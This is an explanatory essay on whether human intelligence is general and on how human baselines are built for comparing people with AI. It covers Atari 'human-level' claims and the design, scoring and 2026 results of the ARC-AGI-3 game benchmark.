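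The proof depends on treating every possible labelling as equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that under this assumption, the examples contain no evidence about cases the program hasn't seen. Nearly all possible labellings are random noise, which nobody could learn to predict.

Real problems usually have more structure than random ones. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) showed that software can compress the labels in many real datasets, which is practically impossible with random labels. They also found that language models assign higher probability to simple number sequences, even before any training. If the world mostly produces simple patterns, a learner biased toward them can do well on a very wide range of problems without contradicting the theorems.

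The no free lunch theorems favour neither generalists nor specialists, because all of them have the same average performance over all possible problems. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready draw the lesson that one should exploit knowledge of the problem at hand. That knowledge might be about proteins, or it might be as broad as the fact that nearby objects tend to affect each other more than distant ones.

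Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy can't divide it among infinitely many tasks without giving each practically nothing. This is a good objection to preparing for every task in advance. But a system that learns tasks as they come up needs energy only for those tasks, and they go on to recommend such a system.

### Learning chess and unscrambling pictures

Humans didn't evolve to play chess, yet a child can learn the rules in an afternoon and play a reasonable game within months. People presumably learn it with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as planning and guessing what someone else will do. Legg and Hutter observed that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue, would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. So the second premise is false if it means that people can learn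 only what evolution selected for.

But chess is a biased example of what humans can learn, because people invented it and probably wouldn't have kept it if they couldn't play it. The same is true of science and aircraft. To find the limits of human learning, we need a task that nobody would have invented for people.

Suppose we rearrange the pixels in thousands of photographs of cats and dogs, using the same random pattern for each, so that no information is lost. A simple neural network that treats each picture as a list of numbers, without regard to which pixels are neighbours, will learn to tell the cats from the dogs as well as it would with the originals. A person will see only coloured static. Practice might help a little if cats and dogs differ in average colour, but it seems very unlikely that anyone would learn to see a cat. Human vision relies on neighbouring points being related,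 and scrambling destroys that relationship.

This example supports LeCun's side much better than chess does, because people seem unable to learn the task by looking, let alone master it. It also shows what Goldfeder and colleagues could mean by a tiny sliver. There are about 10^158 ways to scramble a picture of 100 pixels, and if each is a separate task, people can do almost none of them.

Whether that makes people narrow depends on how we weight the tasks. People almost never need to recognise cats in scrambled images. Describing a typical scramble of 100 pixels takes about 525 extra bits, so on Legg and Hutter's measure, with an ordinary reference machine, the scrambled task gets roughly 2^525 times less weight than the original.

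A person with a computer could also unscramble the images. She could notice that certain pixels nearly always have similar colours, guess that they were once neighbours, and write a program to put them back. Then she could recognise the cats at a glance. Her ability to work out what is wrong and build a tool is much less specialised than her eyes. This supports Hassabis if we let people use tools when we ask what they can learn.

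A learner designed for one purpose can be useful for others. Goldblum and colleagues arranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as if they were pictures, then trained networks designed for vision on them. Neighbouring "pixels" had no special connection, but the networks still learned well enough for the researchers to guarantee mathematically much of their accuracy on new examples. We can't draw conclusions about human brains from this result.

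### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. It doesn't have to be good at all these tasks at once. The researchers propose measuring an SAI by how fast it acquires new skills, which they think is more practical than testing an endless list of tasks.

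Shanahan's AGI can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person. An SAI can learn to beat people at every one of those tasks, so it would be an AGI in Shanahan's sense, although Goldfeder and colleagues would not call it general. They also reject human performance as the benchmark for progress, but the only way to tell whether a machine is an SAI is to compare it with people.

Goldfeder and colleagues don't say what to measure learning speed in. Suppose one system learns to fill in a tax form in an hour by practising on ten million simulated forms, and another takes a day but needs only three examples. The first is faster if speed is measured in time, but slower if it is measured in the number of examples needed. Chollet's measure lowers a system's score for using experience and built-in knowledge, while Goldfeder and colleagues recommend giving a system strong assumptions about the world.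 They mention efficiency "under realistic resource constraints" but give no rule for combining it with speed.

SAI also has no deadline, so a machine that needed a century to learn plumbing could qualify. Its definition leaves "useful" undefined. The paper suggests economic value or social agreement as possible criteria and says the choice makes little difference to its argument. But the choice matters a great deal to anyone designing a test, because it determines which tasks outside human abilities count. SAI is a reasonable aim, but for now it is no easier to assess than some of the definitions the paper criticises as impossible to assess.

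### Which disagreements matter for building AI

Whether to call human intelligence "general" is mostly a question of words. Hassabis and LeCun agree that people can learn an impressive range of things, that they play chess worse than computers, and that finite systems have to specialise somewhat. Hassabis calls human intelligence general because he compares people with other known systems and considers what they could learn with unlimited resources. LeCun does not, because he measures people against all possible problems and considers what they can do in practice.

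The substantive disagreement is about whether to build one system or many. According to The Deep View's *Demis vs. LeCun*, Hassabis wants to combine DeepMind's language models, its Genie world model (which simulates environments) and other systems into "one big model". Goldfeder and colleagues think that the same AI should not both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry. They point out that training a system on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for capacity, although it can help when the tasks have something in common.

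Their main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress on protein structures by concentrating on them. This shows what a specialised system can achieve, but not that a general system with the same resources would have done worse. They also allow that one large model could match specialists by sending each question to a specialised part of itself. Hassabis's big model might work this way, in which case the two proposals are more similar than they sound.

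LeCun also doubts the method behind today's language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. He argues that their mistakes accumulate. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of getting 100 in a row right is about 37 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, so it applies less to systems that check their work, as some of the agents trained by Mirtaheri and colleagues did. LeCun would rather build systems that use a simplified model of the world to predict what will happen and to plan.

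At Davos in January, Hassabis called current models "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and both he and LeCun said large language models were not a path to it (Fortune, 2026). Later in the year, Hassabis still thought AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder, while LeCun has called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said that they still couldn't learn from experience. LeCun's group and Google's researchers therefore largely agree that the machines need adaptability, even if they use different names for the result.

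## How human performance is turned into a standard for machines

To show that a machine adapts as well as a person, researchers need a score for the person. They get one by giving people the same test as the machine, and they call the result a human baseline. The baseline depends partly on what people can do and partly on how the researchers ran the test. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve the grid puzzles that Chollet published with his 2019 paper, notes that its average shows how a worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, "will typically do at the given pay rate". The average might have been different if the researchers had paid only for correct answers, allowed less time or recruited more widely.

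### Who takes the test

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a representative sample of adults, but many researchers use people who are easier to find. *M3-BENCH* (2026) tests how language models behave in games where the players' interests partly conflict. Its human players were 50 workers from Alibaba's crowdsourcing platform, and the paper does not present them as typical of people in general. *PICon* (2026) tests whether a chatbot playing a particular person gives consistent answers under questioning. Its 63 human participants came from snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know.

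*PICon* stopped recruiting once the average scores had stabilized. After each new wave of participants, it compared everyone tested so far with everyone tested before that wave, and never found a significant difference. This check is easy to pass because the two groups are mostly the same people; 53 of the final 63 participants were already in the previous total. The check also can't show how people outside the participants' social circles would have scored, and *PICon* acknowledges that its recruitment method limits how representative the sample is.

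Small samples leave a wide margin of error. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, used three groups of 12 people: high-school students, doctoral students and IT engineers. If one such group averages 70 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the true average for people like them could easily be anywhere from about 60 to 80. With 50 people, the range narrows to about 66 to 74. A machine that scores 75 would therefore be clearly above the true average if 50 people were tested, but might not be if only 12 were.

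How well people do also depends on their preparation and pay. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing and interpreting experiments. It recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. *AwarenessBench* paid people $70 for up to five hours' work, but only if their answers passed quality checks. Paying this way discourages careless guessing, but may not give people a reason to keep thinking about a hard question.

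### Time and tools

Testing people and machines under identical conditions isn't always fair. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that, unlike a person, a program can repeat a task many times without getting tired. The tasks in *M3-BENCH* took each participant 10 to 12 hours, so the researchers spread them over several days with breaks. Fatigue would have made results from the end of a single sitting a poor measure of ability.

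The tools people are allowed to use are a bigger problem for human baselines now that they include AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 people answered about one question every three minutes. They could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Their scores are therefore a baseline for people with AI, which suits a study of how the two can help each other. Using them as scores for unaided people would mean comparing one AI system with people who could consult another.

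Participants in *AwarenessBench* could use calculators and dictionaries but not search engines or chatbots. In *TasteVal*, an AI model writes the experts' code, but the experts have to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI. This is a sensible compromise because the researchers wanted to measure scientific judgement, not programming.

### Whose scores count

At least two experts attempt each task in *TasteVal*, and the best attempt becomes the human baseline. This baseline rises as more people take the test, even if no individual improves. If each expert independently has a 50 per cent chance of solving any given task, the better of two attempts succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and the best of ten succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. The best attempt may also come from a different person on each task, so a machine could score below the baseline and still outscore every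 individual expert.

*H-ARC* suggests that whether any human can solve a problem may be a more durable measure than average performance, since it depends less on pay and time pressure. This measure is useful for checking that a task is possible, but it doesn't describe any one person's ability.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count people who do badly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* excluded participants who failed its attention checks, which is reasonable because people who don't read the questions aren't showing what they can do. But excluding them can change the result considerably. If 80 of 100 participants average 75 points and the other 20, who fail the checks, average 25, the human baseline is 65 with everyone included and 75 without the 20. A machine that scores 70 is above human level only if everyone is included. *M3-BENCH* set its exclusion rules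 in advance, which at least prevents researchers from choosing the rule after seeing which one favours their machine.

Readers can only judge these choices if researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications and resources those people had, and how their test differed from the machine's. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why and provide another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found that the companies' disclosures differed noticeably from what the standard asks for.

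### Benchmarks that people fail

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) complain in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that a surprising number of tests for human-like AI use no human data. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations, and collected about ten answers to each from a pool of 117 paid participants. On average, participants agreed with the official answer only 69.7 per cent of the time.

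The worst result was for a benchmark on judging whether a remark is supportive. People agreed with the answer key 45 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For example, most of them thought "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was at least somewhat supportive, but the answer in the key was "unsupportive". A machine could score 90 per cent on this benchmark by learning to give answers that people often disagree with, and it would then appear to understand support twice as well as they do.

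Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, so their result doesn't cast the same doubt on tests of mathematics. They also distinguish "human-level" systems, which are as accurate as people, from "human-like" ones, which also make similar mistakes and are unsure about similar things.

### Exams designed for people

Examiners have spent decades refining school and professional exams, so using these would avoid most faulty answer keys. But Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter written for the OECD, warns that such exams may not measure machines well. Exam designers wanted to tell people apart, so they left out abilities that all candidates share. His example is a program that can explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but doesn't know whether a watermelon can be folded. A school exam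 includes only the first question, because every pupil can answer the second.

Davis's examples come from systems of about 2020, and today's language models can answer the watermelon question, but his reasoning still holds. A good mark in a law exam is evidence that a graduate can also follow a conversation and recognise when a question makes no sense, because people who can pass the exam can nearly always do these things. A machine may pass the exam without being able to do them. The same doubt applies to Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, because psychologists derived them from people's test scores.

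Exams are also too short to reveal a system's rare mistakes that people would hardly ever make. Davis calls these errors "grotesque" and cites a self-driving car that mistook a truck for a billboard above the road and crashed, killing someone. If a system makes such an error once in 10,000 answers, a 200-question exam has a 98 per cent chance of missing it. Davis recommends including questions that seem too easy to ask, and looking for a system's strengths and weaknesses instead of giving it a score out of 100.

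### What a failure proves

A machine's failure can be as misleading as its success. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence (what someone knows) and performance (what they do on a particular occasion). Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Apparently they know that objects fall, and they drop things because they can't yet control their hands.

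Other failures do reflect missing competence. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak English, but that might be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so his vocal tract was probably not the main obstacle.

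Firestone applies the same approach to programs that recognise pictures. These programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and some will label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". No person would do that when free to describe the pattern in their own words, but when experimenters gave people a similar choice of labels, people's answers agreed with the programs' more often than by chance.

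In another experiment, the researchers gave image-recognition programs a human limitation. Such programs can mistake a cat for a dog after changes to the picture that are too small for people to see. The researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human retina before the programs classified them, then looked for changes that still caused mistakes. Those changes also made the cat look like a dog to people, at least when they saw it only briefly.

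A fair comparison between people and machines sometimes requires testing them on different materials. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly when the patch shrinks below a certain size. The accuracy of object-recognition programs declined gradually, which seemed to show that they saw in a fundamentally different way. But the experimenters had chosen the patches to suit people. When other researchers used patches chosen to suit the programs, the programs' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

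Firestone thought one failure probably did reflect a deep difference. Nine neural networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Some researchers blamed the networks' design, in which signals only travel forwards. A year later, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that networks might not need feedback connections for such visual reasoning tasks. It is therefore hard to be sure that a failure reveals a permanent limit.

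*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) extends the distinction between competence and performance to language models. A model might lose a video game because it can't work out the rules, or because it receives the screen as a long list of numbers. But a machine's supporters can also use the distinction to excuse any failure as a matter of performance. A good explanation of this kind should name the obstacle, so that someone can remove it and see whether the machine then succeeds.

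Critics can judge machines, like other non-humans, against an inflated idea of human competence, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". For example, someone who faults a chatbot for an inconsistent answer may be comparing it with an imagined person who never contradicts himself. A baseline measured from people's performance has defects, but it includes their actual mistakes.

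### "Human-level control" of Atari games

One of the best-known human baselines is the performance of a single professional games tester. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind reported "human-level control" of Atari video games by a program named DQN, which learned by trial and error from only the pixels on the screen and the score. They trained it separately on each of 49 games and compared its performance with that of the tester, who had practised each game for about two hours.

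Scores in different games aren't directly comparable, so researchers in this field use a human-normalised score:

normalised score = (machine's score − random score) ÷ (human's score − random score)

A machine that presses buttons at random scores 0 per cent, and one that equals the human tester scores 100 per cent. DeepMind's researchers set the threshold for human level at 75 per cent, and DQN reached it in 29 of the 49 games.

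One of DQN's failures was Frostbite, a game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. The tester averaged 4,335 points and random play about 66, so human level meant roughly 3,270 points. According to Lake and colleagues, DQN got less than 10 per cent of the tester's score in a controlled test.

They also compared how much practice DQN and the tester had received. DQN saw 200 million frames of each game, equivalent to about 924 hours of play, or more than 450 times as much as the tester. It also went over each frame about eight more times during training. Later versions reached 83 and 96 per cent of the tester's score in Frostbite, but they still learned slowly. After two hours, the tester's total practice time, the version that eventually reached 83 per cent was below 3.5 per cent, hardly better than random play at 1.5 per cent. It reached 19 per cent after 116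 hours and 46 per cent after 231.

Two of the co-authors then tried Frostbite themselves, after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. They practised for no more than 20 minutes. In their last sessions they scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, well above the professional's average. A computer program with the higher score, about 180 per cent, might have been called "superhuman". The experiment was informal and compared single sessions with an average over 30, but it suggests that the baseline was rather low.

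*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) proposes using human world records as the standard instead. That would make "superhuman" mean what most people expect. But a record-holder may have practised a game for years, so the record shows how well a person can eventually play rather than how quickly people learn.

### Two hours of play

After DQN, some researchers tried to reach human level in every game, and others tried to reach it with less practice. Agent57, a later DeepMind system, passed the human benchmark in every game in a larger set of 57, but needed 78 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a system that did the same with 390 million.

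A stricter test, Atari 100k, allows a program only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this is about two hours of play, roughly what the human tester had. Two systems have reached human level overall within this limit: EfficientZero (*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, 2021) and BBF (*Bigger, Better, Faster*, 2023). The table gives each system's play time in one game.

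| System | Play time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 925 hours | At least 75% of the tester's score in 29 of 49 games |
| Agent57 | 41 years | Above the human benchmark in all 57 games |
| System in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* | 75 days | Above the human benchmark in all 57 games |
| EfficientZero and BBF | 2 hours | At or above human level on an average over 26 games |

The average in the last row is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. A system can therefore reach human level on this measure while doing badly in several games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* noted in 2023 that every program that had matched the human in all 26 games had needed far more than two hours' play.

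Some recent work aims to reduce the computing needed. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports a system that took 17 hours on one graphics card to learn from less than two hours of play in the game Breakout. Two other systems with similar overall scores took 27 and 75 hours. The "two hours" therefore measures only how much play a system is given, and it may spend far longer learning from it. By that measure, machines have matched the tester's average with equal practice, but the evidence that they can do so in every game is much weaker.

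### Prior experience

Giving a person and a machine equal time at the controls doesn't give them equal experience. A 30-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours, nearly 190 times as long as DQN played each game. The person has far more experience overall, but DQN has far more experience of Frostbite. Neither comparison is fair. Most of a person's experience is irrelevant to the game, but some of it helps, such as having seen things fall into water, and we can't say how many hours of Frostbite practice that replaces.

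We also don't know how to count evolution when we compare how people and machines learn. Babies' understanding of objects and other people seems to be much the same across cultures, and some animals partly share it. Lake and colleagues take no position on how much of it is innate. If some of it is, newborns already benefit from millions of years of their ancestors' trial and error.

Machines can now start with experience too. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* trained its programs before the two-hour limit began. This makes the comparison fairer in one way, because the human tester also had prior experience, but the two hours then cover only the last part of the programs' learning. Language models start with much more experience. If a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data probably included advice on how to play Frostbite, which came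 out in 1983.

A task can be new to people but familiar to a model, or the reverse. A puzzle in an obscure programming language would be new to most office workers, but a model may have been trained on thousands of programs in that language. Getting a sofa round a corner would be familiar to most adults, who have moved furniture, but new to a model that has only been trained on text about it.

Researchers can make comparisons between humans and machines fairer in several ways. Burnell and colleagues recommend private tests, which keep the answers from the machine but do not control for the experience that people bring to the tests.

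Chollet builds tasks that require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, so someone who has studied law has no advantage over someone who hasn't. The tasks still favour people somewhat, because Chollet chose knowledge that people acquire in early childhood, while a machine has to get it from its training data or its designers. People also can't set aside the rest of what they know. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of a driver looking out for pedestrians, who can't separate what she knows about their appearance and behaviour from her other knowledge.

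Testers can also give people and machines the same budget, as *TasteVal* does for time and computing and Atari 100k does for the amount of play. Matching budgets only controls what happens after the test begins, and the choice of budget can decide the winner. If each gets an hour, a fast program could make thousands of attempts at a puzzle while a person makes ten, but if each gets ten attempts, the person's careful thought would count for more.

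These methods work better together than separately, and ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 test based on unfamiliar games, combines versions of them. They can show whether a person or a machine, with everything each already knows, needs less practice to learn something new. That is the comparison an employer choosing between a clerk and a machine needs, but it can't show which has the better way of learning, because that would require starting both with the same knowledge.

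## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games, scored against people

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. ARC Prize launched it in March 2026 to compare how quickly people and machines learn games that are new to them. It is the third test in a series that began with Chollet's 2019 paper, and ARC Prize built it partly because developers had found ways to prepare for the first two.

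Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle in the first set and five minutes in the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the new games, reports that the best of 913 teams in 2020 solved about 20 per cent of the first set's private puzzles. By October 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 98.5 per cent on the first set and 91.3 per cent on the second.

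ARC Prize suspects that practice explains part of this rise. A program can generate puzzles in the same style and check the answers, so a developer can train a model on millions of them. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning used the puzzles' number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that the training data included such puzzles, though perhaps not deliberately on Google's part.

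### Playing without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what these controls do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

In one of the public games, ls20, the player carries a symbol and has to make it match a target. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several of its levels. The second requires rotating the symbol and refuelling at stations that work only once, so a player who expects to reuse a station runs out of energy. The third adds something that changes the symbol's colour. By the fifth, the marker that rotates the symbol moves, and the player has to time contact with it before the energy runs out.

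Every game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what players learned in the earlier ones. The first level is a tutorial that a player pressing keys at random will sometimes finish, with a chance of 1 in 355 on the game ls20. ARC Prize ran a million random moves on each game to make sure that a player could not finish any later level by luck alone.

As in Chollet's puzzles, the designers assumed only very basic knowledge, so they left out words, numbers and conventions like green for "go". They also considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

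Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private, using 55 to test commercial models and 55 for its prize competition. The private games are harder and mostly have different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should provide limited help. Scores on the public games are less informative because developers can prepare for those games.

### The people who played

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people, although the paper counts 486. The participants were members of the public who attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize paid them about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they finished, and did not mention AI. Each person had one attempt at each game. Staff asked players to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Players could restart their current level but could not return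 to earlier ones.

ARC Prize had ten people try each of 414 candidate games and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Half of the attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes.

Some participants rushed through as many games as they could and gave up on the difficult ones, apparently because they misunderstood the bonus. ARC Prize excluded their sessions. The bonus may also have affected the other players. It rewarded them for finishing a game, however many moves it took, so they had no financial reason to think before pressing a key.

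### How the score works

ARC Prize scores a machine by the number of actions it needs compared with a person. It calls the measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that the machine finishes:

level score = (human baseline ÷ machine's actions)²

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level with a baseline of 10 actions. A machine that also takes 10 earns 100 per cent, one that takes 20 earns 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 earns 1 per cent. Squaring the ratio makes trial and error expensive. (To save money, ARC Prize stops its own test runs at five times the baseline, so in practice a machine that finishes a level earns at least 4 per cent for it.)

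Each level is weighted by its number, so the sixth level counts six times as much as the first. A machine can score at most 115 per cent on a level, and its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished. The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical machine on a six-level game.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Machine's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
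|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 115% (capped) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 120 | 11% | 0.56 |
| 6 | 50 | Stopped at 250 | 0% | 0.00 |

The weights add up to 21, so the machine scores 7.71 ÷ 21, or 37 per cent, despite finishing five of the six levels. Its overall result is the average of its scores on all the games.

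Moves in the game count as actions, and so do level restarts, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains. Reasoning between moves does not count, however long it takes.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the human baseline as the median among players who completed the level, and the paper and the scoring documentation agree. ARC Prize ranks these players by the number of actions they took and uses the middle player's count, or the higher of the middle two. If four people finished, the third-lowest count sets the baseline. People who didn't finish are excluded, so the machine is compared with a typical successful player, who on the hardest levels may be one of only two people out of ten.

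The scoring rules were stricter at first. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the baseline was the second-best of ten players and that no level could earn more than 100 per cent. ARC Prize changed both rules in April. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the shortest solution out of reach, so a strict baseline could lower a player's score because of bad luck. Under the old cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level would also score less than 100 per cent overall, however easily they beat it on the others. The new cap of 115 per cent allows high scores on some levels to make up for a slightly low score on another.

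The April changes raised the scores of both people and machines by only about half a percentage point. The old and new rules pick the same person on any level that only two or three people finished, which includes the last level of five of the 25 public games.

### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. It revised or dropped games that didn't meet this standard. The figure doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. In ARC Prize's table of results for the public games, 145 of 342 plays (about 42 per cent) reached the end. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The rate on the harder private games may well be lower.

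The forum user momom2 objected in *momom2's Shortform* that comparing "100%" for people with less than 1 per cent for machines was "basically p-hacking" (choosing a measure that gives the desired result). With Claude's help, momom2 estimated from ARC Prize's charts that the average person scores between 40 and 80 per cent.

The public table gives a firmer upper limit. Even if every player had been perfectly efficient on each level they finished, the average score over the 25 games would be at most about 64 per cent, because unfinished levels earn nothing. The real average must be lower, because many people took more actions than the baseline. So momom2 is right that people don't score 100 per cent on the scale used for machines. But "p-hacking" seems too harsh for a rule that ARC Prize published along with the data, and even a human average of 40 per cent would have been far above any model's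 score in March.

### Machine scores, March to November 2026

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. OpenAI's score then rose to 0.43 per cent with GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's fell to 0.18 per cent with Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to explain these results.

The most common problem was that a model described what a key did but didn't use that knowledge. In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the corner. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had noted that one key turned the bucket and another poured or dipped the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout, the old game of knocking out bricks with a ball.

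A third problem shows why it matters that the levels build on one another. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did that happened to work there. The second level required the real rule, but the model kept applying its old theory and never recovered. The run would have counted as a success on a test with only one level per game.

Scores then rose quickly. On ARC Prize's standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in the summer. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same set-up in September, and 99.9 per cent with a different one.

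Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent in October, then Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent in November. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either set-up, so these scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7 per cent.

Some models that do very well on the old puzzles fail at the games. Inkling 2 Small, made by Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in November and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Either learning a game by playing it takes something the puzzles don't test, or practice accounts for much of the model's success on the puzzles.

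### Two harnesses

The two set-ups differ in what the model keeps between moves. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The rest of its reasoning disappears after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A person in the same position would forget their reasoning after each move and have to rely on a notebook.

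OpenAI objected to this arrangement in July. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that commercial developers adapt the harness to each model, whereas ARC Prize deliberately uses a generic one. One of the two settings keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material instead of cutting it off when the context window fills up. ARC Prize replied that a uniform harness makes comparisons between companies fair.

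ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses. Its Provider Adapter harness includes OpenAI's two features. Astra scored 96.7 per cent on that harness with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent.

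The Standard harness is the right one for comparing companies' models, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a machine with a person, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking. The Provider Adapter's features are general ones that any developer can use, and it contains no advice about the games. ARC Prize had warned in its paper against harnesses that do. For example, one built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game and left it at 0 on another. Still, ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness too.

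Even Astra's lower score, 62.7 per cent, may match or exceed the human average. Average players could have scored at most about 64 per cent on the public games, and Astra earned its 62.7 per cent on harder games, for which nobody has published the average person's score.

### What a game costs

ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the run that scored 99.9 per cent, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The run that scored 62.7 per cent cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. A participant in the human study cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

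People often failed to finish, though. If they finished 42 per cent of the private games, as they did with the public ones, each finished game cost about $35, including the $5 bonus. At that rate, Astra cost roughly ten times as much per finished game. The ratio would be somewhat lower if people finished fewer of the private games.

ARC Prize also estimates that a player's brain would use 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. This figure can't fairly be compared with what a company charges for using its model, because that price also has to cover chips, staff and buildings.

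The costs matter because the score doesn't include them. A machine can consider thousands of possible moves before making one, and only the move it makes counts as an action. *Human-relative action efficiency* therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needs, but not how much thinking the player does with that experience. The two-hour limit in Atari 100k similarly limits experience rather than thinking.

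### Human parity, but not AGI

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. It says Astra has surpassed human parity on this measure. These figures come from the Provider Adapter run at maximum reasoning effort, which scored 98.6 per cent overall. The run that scored 99.9 per cent used the lower "high" setting.

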